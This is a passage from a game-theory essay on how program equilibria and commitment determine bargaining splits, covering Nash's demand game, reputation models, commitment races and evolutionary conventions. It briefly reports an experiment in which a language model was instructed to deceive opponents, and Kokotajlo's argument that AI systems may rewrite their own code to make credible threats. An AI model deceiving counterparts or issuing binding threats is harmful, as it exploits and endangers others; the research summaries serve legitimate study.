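The method also gives an answer in the altered game, where symmetry did not. Along the edge on which A always cooperates, 4*a* + 3*b* = 14. The two players' increases are equally risky when 4*a* and 3*b* both equal 7, so *a* is 1.75 and *b* is about 2.33. This gives the split (2.75, 3.33), which the players reach if B cooperates with probability 11/12.

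| Split in the altered game | Gains (A, B) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4.33 | 1, 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2.75, 3.33 | 1.75, 2.33 | 4.08 |
| 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 3.67, 2 | 2.67, 1 | 2.67 |

B's better opportunity thus gives B an extra third of a point and leaves A with a quarter of a point less. Doubling all of B's payoffs would double every product in the table and leave the largest one in the same row, so the answer doesn't depend on the scale used for the payoffs. Some models of adaptive play in populations lead to a similar split in a different way.

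### How much depends on the kind of uncertainty

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant", in a passage that Duman and Trockel quote. Later theorists, including Eric van Damme, made Nash's argument precise and confirmed it. Duman and Trockel then found that the same method could also support other splits.

They instead let the risk affect the two players differently. When the demands are slightly too high, A's chance of getting its demand is *h* raised to one power and B's is *h* raised to another. In the running example, powers of 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B make (2, 3.67) the limit. Where *h* is 0.9, A acts as if the chance of success were 77 per cent, and B as if it were 94 per cent. This exactly offsets the fourfold difference in risk at that split. Duman and Trockel prove that, on a smooth frontier, each efficient equilibrium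 in which both players gain is the stable one for exactly one pair of weights.

This weakens Nash's result without making it arbitrary. If incompatible demands always leave both players with nothing, and both assess the odds the same way, their risks are the same and Nash's answer follows. Duman and Trockel's version requires the players to have different beliefs or to fail on different occasions. In the running example, the bend at (3, 3) also keeps that split as the limit as long as neither player's power is more than 1.5 times the other's.

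Other changes to the demand game can select different splits. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys many such procedures. One of them, by Nejat Anbarci and John Boyd, has fixed probabilities of breakdown and gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the altered game, this split would be about (2.71, 3.39) instead of (2.75, 3.33). The difference is small here, but the players would still have to know which procedure they were using.

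Programs that read code may not face Nash's uncertainty. If B submits a copy-checking program, a 1 per cent increase in A's demand changes A's text and brings certain punishment, so A has no small risk to weigh against a small gain. Nash's argument applies only to programs that state a demand and accept any compatible one. But if even these programs know the payoffs, they can calculate exactly whether two demands are compatible. Then *h* drops from 1 to 0 at the frontier, and every split is an equilibrium again.

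Reading code does not reveal facts that the principals don't know, such as how much a joint project will earn. This uncertainty could restore Nash's argument if the programs must name fixed amounts. But if the programs learn the facts before acting, they can apply a rule instead, such as giving A 30 per cent of the largest surplus it could get from any split. Two programs with the same rule would always make compatible demands, whatever the percentage, so uncertainty about the frontier would not favour one percentage over another.

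### Stubborn opponents

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) derives Nash's division from uncertainty about the opponent. Two players repeat a base game and make each other offers as they play. Either can accept the other's offer at any time, which creates an enforceable contract for the rest of the game. Without further assumptions, any split can be an equilibrium.

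Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that each player is stubborn. In the simplest case, a stubborn player makes one fixed demand, never accepts less, and repeats the same action until the other side gives in. All players announce a position at the start. Stubborn players announce theirs truthfully, but normal players can pretend to be stubborn. If the positions conflict, each player waits for the other to concede.

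Suppose that both players defect while they wait, so each gets 1. A demands 3, which would leave B with 3, while B demands 3.67, which would leave A with 2. Waiting costs B the 2 points of surplus that it could have had by accepting at once. It is worthwhile only because A might concede, which would give B an extra 0.67 from then on. If *r* is the interest rate, the rate at which A must concede to keep B indifferent is

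*r* × (3 − 1) / (3.67 − 3) = 3*r*.

B's concession rate is *r* × (2 − 1) / (3 − 2) = *r*. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, A would concede at 15 per cent per period and B at 5 per cent.

A's higher concession rate is an advantage. A normal A would probably have conceded early, so each further period without a concession is strong evidence that A is stubborn, and A's reputation for stubbornness grows three times as fast as B's. In equilibrium, however, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. This is possible only if B concedes immediately with high probability, so that a B that doesn't concede at the start already looks much more likely to be stubborn.

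If each player begins with a probability η of being stubborn, B concedes at the start with probability 1 − η<sup>2/3</sup>. For η = 1/1000 this is 99 per cent, and A's expected payoff is about 2.99. If A had also demanded 3.67, their concession rates would have been equal, neither player would have conceded at the start, and each would have had an expected payoff of only 2.

The connection with Nash's answer is exact when both players defect while waiting. Let A's proposed split give gains of *a*₁ and *b*₁, and let B's give *a*₂ and *b*₂. A's rate is *rb*₁ / (*b*₂ − *b*₁), and B's is *ra*₂ / (*a*₁ − *a*₂). A's is higher when

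*b*₁(*a*₁ − *a*₂) > *a*₂(*b*₂ − *b*₁),

which simplifies to *a*₁*b*₁ > *a*₂*b*₂. The advantage goes to the player whose proposal has the larger product of gains. Nobody can therefore beat a player who proposes the split with the largest product.

In the altered game, suppose B proposes this split, (2.75, 3.33), and A proposes (3, 3). B has the advantage because its rate is 7*r* and A's is 6*r*. But the probability that A concedes at once is only 1 − η<sup>1/7</sup>, which is 63 per cent for η = 1/1000 and 86 per cent for η = 1/1,000,000. When two proposals are almost equally good, the prediction is sharp only if the probability of stubbornness is extremely small.

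Abreu and Pearce also allow stubborn players to follow complicated strategies that change over time or respond to the opponent. The division stays the same, and a player can secure it by making one constant demand. Their result requires several conditions:

- The players can sign enforceable contracts.
- Delay is costly, and both players discount it at the same rate.
- Each player might be a stubborn type that makes exactly Nash's demand.
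- The chance of stubbornness is small on both sides, and neither player's chance is vastly larger than the other's.
- Stubborn players reveal which type they are from the start.

*Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) shows how much the outcome depends on the last condition. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, the players divide a total of 2, and mutual defection gives them nothing. If the only stubborn type demands 1 and never gives in, each normal player gets 1. Wolitzky then adds a soft type that makes the same demand but may accept a lower offer at any moment.

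If nine out of ten stubborn players are soft, a normal player who imitates the tough type will probably be taken for a soft one. The other player therefore waits for a concession, and gives in once all the soft types would have conceded. With an interest rate of 5 per cent this takes about 46 periods, and a payoff of 1 received then is worth only 0.1 at the start. Anyone who expects more than 0.1 without imitating the tough type does better not to imitate it, so any division between (0.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 0.1) can be an equilibrium. If soft types are even more common, almost every split can be an equilibrium again.

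Reading code would help with Wolitzky's objection, because it distinguishes a program that sometimes accepts less from one that never does. Programs can also replace the enforceable contracts. But reading code removes the uncertainty that the result depends on. If a normal player's program imitates a stubborn one and gives in later, its code contains the instruction to give in, so the other program can read that instruction and wait.

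A principal who wants a stubborn program therefore has to submit one that is actually stubborn. Both principals submit at the same time, so they again face the choice among programs such as High-A, Middle and High-B. A small chance of a stubborn opponent has little effect on that choice. If A expects Middle but thinks there is a one in 1000 chance that B will insist on High-B, A still does best by submitting Middle. In Abreu and Pearce's game, such a small chance matters because it grows as the players wait, but here each principal submits only once, so it stays small.

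If the principals can withdraw their programs and submit new ones, however, the code shows what a program will do but not how long its principal will keep using it. If delay reduces the principals' payoffs, a principal can build a reputation for refusing to change its program, and Abreu and Pearce's argument could apply to the principals even though the programs can read each other's code.

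## Does moving first or having a better fallback settle the split?

Until now, both principals have submitted their programs at the same time. Suppose instead that A publishes a program that A can no longer change, and that B reads it before submitting one. A could publish this:

> If the other program's text is exactly "always cooperate", cooperate with probability 0.35. Otherwise, defect.

B gets 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 by submitting "always cooperate" and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so B accepts and A gets 5 − 2 × 0.35 = 4.30. A can bring the probability as close to 1/3 as it likes, which gives A almost 4.33 and leaves B barely above 1. If B publishes first, B can do the same to A. The order of publication therefore selects one of the two most lopsided splits.

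### What the first mover can take

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. A's program goes further by committing A to a response to each program B might submit. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study such commitments between smart contracts, which are public blockchain programs that their creators cannot alter once deployed. In one of their examples, player 2 can give player 1 a coin or keep it, and player 1 can then trigger a nuclear war. Player 2 would normally keep the coin, because player 1 would not start a war over it. But if player 1 first deploys a contract that automatically starts the war unless it receives the coin, player 2 hands the coin over. Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that deploying first is generally an advantage.

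How large the advantage is depends on what the first mover can promise. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a procedure for finding the first mover's best commitment when both players choose definite actions:

1. Take the outcome that the first mover likes best.
2. For each other action the second player could choose, find the reply that hurts the second player most.
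3. If the second player cannot gain by choosing one of those actions, commit to the outcome and the replies. Otherwise, discard the outcome and try the next best.

When A moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it likes (5, 0) best, but B can get 1 by defecting, so A has to settle for (3, 3), the next best. B accepts because if it defects, A defects too and B gets only 1. The outcome is the same if B moves first. So the order makes no difference here when programs can output only definite actions. The first mover can push the other player down to 1 only with a program that randomizes.

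Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that, with two players, committing first is never worse than committing second. Suppose that B commits first and the outcome is X. No action guarantees B more than it gets from X, because otherwise B would have committed to that action. So if A commits first instead, A can answer each of B's other actions in a way that leaves B no better off than at X. A can therefore secure X, and perhaps something better.

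This fails with three players. In one game, two allies have identical payoffs and the third player wants a different outcome. One ally has no effective threat against the third player. Both allies get 1 if this weaker ally commits first, and 2 if the other ally commits first and the weaker one commits last.

### When the second player has already decided to refuse

B accepted 1.05 because B chose its program after reading A's, when refusing could only lower B's payoff. Now suppose B has already committed to defecting against any program that leaves B less than 4.30, and A can read this policy before publishing its own program. A's program above would then earn A only 1, so A does best by offering B 4.30 and keeping 1.05.

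B still submits second but now gets the larger share. The split depends on who first fixes a policy that the other player sees in time to adapt to it. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the sealed letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation deters an attack. But if the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike whenever the letter orders retaliation, and each side knows the other's orders, the prime minister can no longer use the letter as a deterrent.

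If A and B each fix a policy before seeing the other's, they are again choosing simultaneously. Two policies that each demand 4.30 lead to mutual defection, while any two policies that demand the same split are an equilibrium, so the split is as unsettled as it was with programs.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how much people exploit an early commitment. Two people divided 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. For players who care only about money, theory predicts the following:

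- With no commitments, the proposer takes all 12 euros, because the responder gains nothing by rejecting.
- If the responder can first commit to a minimum, the responder demands 10 and the proposer keeps 2.
- If both can commit at once, any two demands that add up to 12 can be an equilibrium, as long as the proposer gets at least 2. The proposer does better to wait, however, since it can then adjust its proposal to whatever the responder has demanded. This again gives the responder 10.

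Without commitments, proposers took the larger share. But responders who could commit asked for about half or slightly more, and when both could commit, both mostly asked for half. In late rounds, almost every pair agreed in the two versions with commitments, while rejections remained common in the version without them. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. Programs would limit their demands in the same way only if their principals wrote them to do so.

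### Commitment races

If the first policy wins, each player has a reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in a widely discussed forum post, *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019). The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about:

1. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when giving in is cheaper, and threatens others when it expects them to give in.
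2. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the later one does.
3. Each agent gains by committing early, before it has learned or thought as much as it otherwise would.
4. Agents that commit early, without knowing of each other's commitments, may lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

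An agent that predicts another's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the other agent has not yet acted, so "moving first" here does not mean acting earlier in time.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war. In the altered game, where B gets 7 for defecting alone, the Nash solution is (2.75, 3.33) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (2.71, 3.39). If A refuses anything below 2.75 and B refuses anything below 3.39, both defect and each gets 1. Either solution would have given A at least 1.71 more and B at least 2.33 more, and the two solutions differ by only a few hundredths of a point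 for each player.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that such agents must still decide when to stop thinking, and the advantage of committing early pushes them to stop too soon. They would jointly gain if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing before the other.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system can bind itself by changing its own code, that its threats may be more credible, and that others may find it harder to retaliate. A third objection is that a system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before it is too late" would fall for many similar arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He is also not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

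A more direct reply is for B to commit before looking at A's program, since A gains from publishing early only if B reads that program and adapts to it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, relied on this idea (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that if both sides have raced and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution keeps the overlap from escalating into disaster.

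Not looking removes the first mover's advantage. But if both players refuse to look, they are choosing simultaneously, which leaves every split available. B could also refuse unfair terms only some of the time, or the players could renegotiate after a clash, but they would still need a view of which terms are fair.

### Commitments in a prescribed order

A third party could stop the race by setting the order of commitments. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) considers games in which players move in turn and see each other's moves. Before play, a mediator who doesn't know the payoffs goes through the decision points one at a time. At each one, the player who would move there may make an unconditional, public commitment to an action.

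In a Prisoner's Dilemma where A moves first, B can commit to cooperating if A cooperates. B would still defect if A defected, so A cooperates and both get 3. In any two-player game where neither player is indifferent between different outcomes, the result is provably unique and efficient if the mediator completes each branch of the game before moving on and asks about later decisions before earlier ones.

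More than one order fits this description, however, and different orders can lead to different splits. Suppose player 1 first chooses between two branches. On the left, player 1 then chooses between (1, 2) and (0, 0). On the right, player 2 chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 0). If player 2 commits first, it commits to (0, 0) on the right, so player 1 goes left and takes (1, 2). If player 1 commits first, it commits to (0, 0) on the left and goes right, where player 2 chooses (2, 1). Whichever player commits first gets the outcome it prefers. The mediator therefore guarantees efficiency without knowing the payoffs, but its choice of order determines who benefits.

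With four players, the outcome can even be inefficient. In another example, player 3 commits first and can keep an outcome that pays everyone 3 or replace it with one that pays everyone 1. If player 3 keeps it, player 4 can safely commit to an outcome that pays player 3 −3 and everyone else 4. Replacing it gives player 3 a credible threat that deters player 4, so player 3 replaces it and everyone gets 1. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proves that another kind of commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency, but an efficient outcome can still split the gains in any way.

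The players can also choose when to commit. In *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (Dutta and Ishii 2016), two players act simultaneously over several rounds. In each round, a player can permanently remove some of its own actions, which slightly reduces its payoff, give up the right to remove any more, or wait. After a round in which neither player removes actions or gives up that right, they play the game with the actions that remain.

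In pure coordination games and stag hunts, this produces a unique outcome, the best one for both players. The players don't have to remove any actions to reach it, because a player who expected a worse outcome could force the best one by committing.

Other games have no such guarantee. An earlier version, *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii 2013), includes a game whose only equilibrium without commitment gives each player 8, but the option to commit adds another outcome that gives each 6. Commitment also doesn't settle the choice between High-A and High-B. If A removes every program except High-A, B does best by submitting High-A, and if B removes every program except High-B, A does best by submitting High-B.

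### Commitments that cost something or may fail

Suppose both players can make a binding demand before they negotiate, at a small cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, find that one side takes the whole surplus in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. In the running example, both players committing to (3, 3) is not an equilibrium, because A could avoid the cost by not committing and still accept the 3 that B's demand leaves. But once B expects A not to commit, B can demand nearly everything. The same holds with the roles reversed, so there are two such equilibria. In the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, they randomise and probably fail to agree.

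*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises a 2008 result by Ellingsen and Miettinen that if bargainers' commitments might fail, both sides may be unable to avoid making aggressive, incompatible demands.

Suppose that players whose commitments both fail settle on (3, 3). Trying to commit is then worthwhile for A only if it demands more than 3, and the same is true for B. Two such demands are incompatible, so each player may as well demand almost 4.33 and hope that only the other's commitment fails. If each commitment holds with probability 0.8, both hold 64 per cent of the time, and each player then gets 1. Overall, each player averages about 1.61. If one player stopped trying to commit, it would average only 1.4, so neither has a reason to stop.

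In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off at random and let negotiators make new ones, which leads to a war of attrition where negotiators agree only after a delay. Hang and Wen find that when several negotiators commit one after another, they agree immediately, but the first whose commitment succeeds effectively makes the proposal.

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each player can back down at a cost that only that player knows. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that players may then fail to agree, and that every equilibrium involves some risk of this when high costs are unlikely. The risk arises because each player expects the other to probably back down, which makes an aggressive demand a good gamble for both.

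A penalty for backing down can also select a single split. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023), two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player can hold firm or accept the other's offer and take a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. If both hold firm, they try again in the next period, and both lose from the delay.

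Suppose the players divide a total of 1, each period of delay reduces its value by 5 per cent, and backing down costs a player 10 times the amount conceded. Could A and B keep agreeing on 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B? If A raises its demand by *d*:

- A holds firm only if backing down would cost more than waiting one period, so 10*d* must be more than 0.05 × 0.4. This requires *d* to be above 0.002.
- B gives in only if the concession and its cost, 11*d* in total, are less than the 0.05 × 0.6 that B would lose by waiting. This requires *d* to be below about 0.0027.

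A can therefore demand an extra 0.0025 and get it, so the agreement does not last. At an equal division, A would hold firm only for *d* above 0.0025 and B would give in only for *d* below about 0.0023, so no increase meets both conditions. The divisions that last give A between 47.6 and 52.4 per cent. If the loss from backing down is 100 times the amount conceded, the range shrinks to between 49.75 and 50.25 per cent.

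As these costs rise further, only one division remains, and it depends on the players' patience and the ratio of their costs. If backing down costs A twice as much as it costs B, or if A loses half as much as B from delay, A gets twice B's surplus. In the running example, this rule gives (3.5, 2.25).

If principals can withdraw a published program at some cost, their patience and their costs of backing down could plausibly settle the split. But the base game includes neither. If neither side can back down, there are no such costs to compare, and many divisions can again be equilibria.

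Players may also be able to revise their plans without penalty until a deadline. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2014) study players whose chances to revise arrive at random. Which equilibrium they reach depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets to revise, which is another feature of the procedure.

### Talking before play

Talk without commitment can have a similar effect to moving first if only one player can speak and the other believes it. If both can speak, each can announce its favourite program as credibly as the other, so talk has the same problem as the signals discussed earlier.

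Talk helps more when the players want the same thing. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos tested communication in a minimum-effort game, where each person chooses how hard to work and the lowest effort limits what the group achieves. When players could gradually commit to what they said, theory predicted only the efficient outcome, and participants earned more than they did with non-binding talk. All the players preferred that outcome, so they needed help reaching it but had no conflict over the division to settle.

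### Better fallbacks and harsher punishments

A player can also strengthen its position by improving what it gets without an agreement. Suppose A could rent its disk space to an outsider and get 2 for certain, while B would still get 1. A's minimax payoff then rises from 1 to 2. On the edge of the frontier where A always cooperates, A's payoff is 3*q*, so *q* must be at least 2/3. The most B can get therefore falls from 4.33 to 3.67.

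The splits now run from (2, 3.67) through (3, 3) to (4.33, 1), which is three-quarters of the original line. If B's fallback also rises to 2, half the line remains. The line shrinks to a point only when the fallbacks lie on the efficient frontier, which leaves no surplus to divide.

How much A gains from its better fallback depends on how the players choose among the remaining splits:

| How the players choose | Both fallbacks are 1 | A's fallback is 2 |
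|---|---|---|
| A publishes first | nearly 4.33, 1 | nearly 4.33, 1 |
| B publishes first | 1, nearly 4.33 | 2, nearly 3.67 |
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Largest product of gains | 3, 3 | 3.17, 2.75 |
| Same fraction of the largest possible gain | 3, 3 | 3.32, 2.51 |

A's extra point of fallback raises its payoff by one point if B publishes first, but doesn't change it if A publishes first. The experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen has the same structure. In theory, the proposer's fallback of 2 euros makes no difference when the proposer can take all 12, but it means that a responder who commits first can take at most 10.

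Harsher punishments widen the range of splits. If A could hold B to 0.5 instead of 1, A could demand splits in which it cooperates only one time in six, and its highest payoff would rise from 4.33 to 4.67. The threat can work even if the punishment also hurts A, because A never has to carry it out if B accepts. But if the two programs aim at different splits, A has to carry it out, and both players end up worse off.

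## Do evolution, learning or convention settle on one split?

Suppose that many pairs of principals, rather than just one, play the same game over the years, copy programs that have earned well and learn from past agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, theorists at first hoped that evolutionary models would solve the problem of choosing between equilibria. Some of these models select a single split, but which one depends on who copies whom, what the principals remember and what kind of program they use.

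### Newcomers that recognise each other

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Some games have several such strategies, and some of these pay everyone less than others. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described a newcomer that can displace the worse ones:

1. Newcomers carry a signal that costs them nothing.
2. Against anyone without the signal, they play the established strategy, so they earn as much as everyone else.
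3. Against each other, they play the better strategy and earn more.

In a stag hunt where everyone hunts rabbits, newcomers who recognize each other by a signal would hunt stags together and rabbits with everyone else. Robson called this signal a secret handshake.

The better outcome must itself be stable, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma without code-reading it is not, because a later arrival could copy the newcomers' signal, defect and get 5 from each of them. In a program game, the signal can be the program's text, which a defector cannot fake. Suppose everyone submits "always defect" and a share *x* of the principals switch to Middle, the copy-checking program that aims at (3, 3). They get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 2*x*, while the others still get 1. Middle therefore spreads from any starting share, though slowly at first.

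A common model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows when the program earns more than average. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that replicator dynamics produced more cooperation when programs were more transparent to each other.

The handshake also requires the established population to ignore the signal, but copy-checking programs punish any text that differs from their own. Suppose everyone submits a wasteful copy-checker that gives each player 2. If newcomers with Middle make up a share *x* of the population, they still average 1 + 2*x*, while the established programs average 2 − *x*. The newcomers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population. Reading code thus makes it easy to leave mutual defection, but it can also keep a mediocre agreement in place.

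Even where the handshake works, it selects efficient outcomes but not a particular split among them. Suppose that A's and B's principals come from separate populations, and that everyone uses High-B, which gives A 2 and B 3.67. If newcomers on both sides play Middle with each other, A's side gains 1 per meeting and B's side loses 0.67. The newcomers on B's side then earn less than the rest of their population and die out.

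The result changes if all principals belong to one population and chance assigns their roles. The average payoff is then 2.83 under High-B and 3 under Middle, so a handshake can move the population from High-B to Middle but not back. This process favours the split with the largest total payoff, which need not be even. In the altered game, where B gets 7 for defecting alone, the total is 6 at (3, 3) and almost 6.67 near (1, 5.67), so principals who are equally likely to take either role do best with a split that gives nearly all the surplus to whoever is B.

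### Conventions built from past bargains

H. Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) studies bargaining between two separate groups, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, two players, one from each group, play Nash's demand game, in which both get what they ask for if their demands are compatible. Each player looks at a random sample of recent bargains and makes the demand that would have done best against the other group's demands in that sample. Occasionally a player demands something arbitrary by mistake.

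If everyone has recently agreed on the same split, any sample of recent agreements contains only that split, so players repeat it. Any split can therefore become a convention. Only a run of mistakes can dislodge it, and some conventions take a longer run to dislodge than others.

At the split (2, 3.67), A gains 1 and B gains 2.67. Each player samples 30 bargains. If some players on A's side mistakenly demand 0.3 more, B can either lower its own demand by 0.2 or keep it and lose the whole 2.67 whenever it meets one of these higher demands. B does better to lower its demand once the higher demands make up 7.5 per cent of its sample, which takes three mistakes. If players on B's side mistakenly demand 0.2 more, A would lose 0.3 of its gain of 1 by lowering its demand to match. A therefore keeps its demand until the mistakes make up 30 per cent of its sample, which takes nine.

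When mistakes are rare, nine mistakes close together are far less likely than three, so the convention drifts in A's favour. At (3, 3), a step of the same size in either direction takes five mistakes. The population therefore leaves (2, 3.67) more easily than (3, 3).

Young proved that, as mistakes become rarer and the possible demands more finely spaced, the population spends almost all its time near the split with the largest product of gains. This split is the Nash bargaining solution, although none of the players calculates it.

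The proof assumes that both sides sample the same number of bargains. If one side samples more, it gets more. In the running example, if A's side samples twice as many, misleading it takes twice as many mistakes, and the long-run convention moves to about (3.22, 2.67).

Copy-checking programs change the calculation, because a program that asks for slightly less still doesn't match the other side's program. Suppose the principals choose among High-A, Middle and High-B, and High-B is the convention. A principal on A's side gains 1 when both sides submit High-B and 2.67 when both submit High-A. Switching to High-A gives that principal a higher expected gain once more than 27 per cent of the sampled programs from B's side are High-A. If Middle is the convention, the threshold is 43 per cent. A convention is easiest to displace when it gives one side only a small fraction of the most that side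 could get.

Young's *Conventional Contracts* (1998) analysed all-or-nothing agreements of this kind and found that the long-run convention lies close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the altered game, that solution differs slightly from Nash's. So the split a population reaches can depend on whether programs accept any compatible demand or only an exact match.

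Both results describe the very long run. If mistakes are rare, a lopsided convention can outlast everyone who uses it, and the split a given pair of principals gets will then depend mostly on history. The models also require many pairs who play the same game and can see a record of earlier agreements, which two principals who meet once don't have.

### Focal programs

People who have no shared history can still coordinate if one option stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to choose heads or tails and told them they would win only if their partner chose the same, and 36 of 42 chose heads. Most respondents chose Grand Central Station when he asked where they would meet someone in New York without having arranged a place.

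Schelling also tried a version with a conflict of interest. If both players chose heads, the first got $3 and the second $2, and if both chose tails these amounts were reversed. Sixteen of the 22 people in the first role chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in the second, so most people in the second role accepted the smaller prize. If everyone had tried for $3, nobody would have won anything. With the choices people actually made, a randomly chosen pair would have matched 58 per cent of the time.

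This effect can be fragile. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) that labels that helped two people coordinate when their payoffs were equal could fail when the payoffs differed even slightly.

A program can be focal because it is short, well known or the default in a software library. Each program has a target split built in, so principals who coordinate on its text also coordinate on the split. "Cooperate with exact copies, otherwise defect" is an obvious choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it leads to (3, 3). But if the standard library contained only High-B, a principal on A's side who expected others to use it would use it too, because 2 is better than 1. A program can therefore be focal without being fair, as long as each side expects the other to choose it.

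Language models may share focal programs because they learn from similar texts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that texts about strategy in the models' training data may have influenced the programs in their experiments. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which such texts discuss at length.

### Programs written by language models

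*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an early practical attempt at program games, a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so difficult that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

Language models have made the analysis easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model Kimi-K2 one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. Agents with these instructions played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Each pairing had ten runs, and in each run the agents rewrote their programs over ten matches.

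The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later, when the agents mostly adapted between matches instead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which instruction would spread under replicator dynamics:

- In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.
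- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

Both games allow several efficient splits, since players can agree to take turns having the advantage. But the calculation compares instructions, and an instruction such as "maximise your payoff" does not specify a split. The two positions in each game are also identical, so a player's position gives no reason to claim more.

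In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model o4-mini wrote a program for one player in response to the other player's code and revised it using test results and payoffs. It then did the same for the other player. In three small games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In one of these games, the Climbing Game, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the second instead. In a fourth task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and worsened in later rounds.

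None of these tasks tests how players divide gains, because both players always receive the same payoff in the three small games and the grid task is fully cooperative. If the players' interests conflicted, the method itself would affect which split they reached, because it keeps the pair of programs with the largest total payoff and creates each new program as a response to an existing one. In the table of High-A, Middle and High-B, the second player would copy whichever program the first started with, and neither would then have a reason to change.

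### Learners that can see each other's parameters

Other experiments replace code with numbers that a learning algorithm adjusts. In Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player has one parameter, and a higher value makes that player more likely to cooperate. The parameter also affects the other player's probability of cooperating, and γ sets the strength of this effect. At γ = 0, neither player responds to the other.

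One of their games has the same payoffs as the running example. Suppose both players currently cooperate half the time. If A becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, this costs A 1.5 points per unit of added probability:

½ × (5 − 3) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1.5.

A unit of added probability that B cooperates is worth 3.5 to A:

½ × (3 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 1) = 3.5.

A therefore gains by raising its own parameter if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, which means γ must be above 3/7. Players who follow their own short-term interest drift towards defection below this value and towards cooperation above it. In the simulations, the switch between defection and cooperation happened near the predicted value. Full cooperation is also an equilibrium at γ = 1.5. At γ = 0.7, learning that starts near the midpoint initially moves towards cooperation, but full cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player could gain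 about 1 point by changing its parameter.

The players did not reliably learn this responsiveness on their own. A small neural network that had to learn how strongly to respond reached high payoffs when it started at a strength of 1.5, but not reliably when it started at zero.

Todorov and colleagues also studied a stag hunt, a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In their version of Chicken, two players who swerve get 3 each, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and leaves the other 1. These three outcomes are all efficient and add up to 6, so they differ only in how the total is divided. But the paper reports only the players' average probability of cooperating and their total payoff, neither of which shows who gets the larger share.

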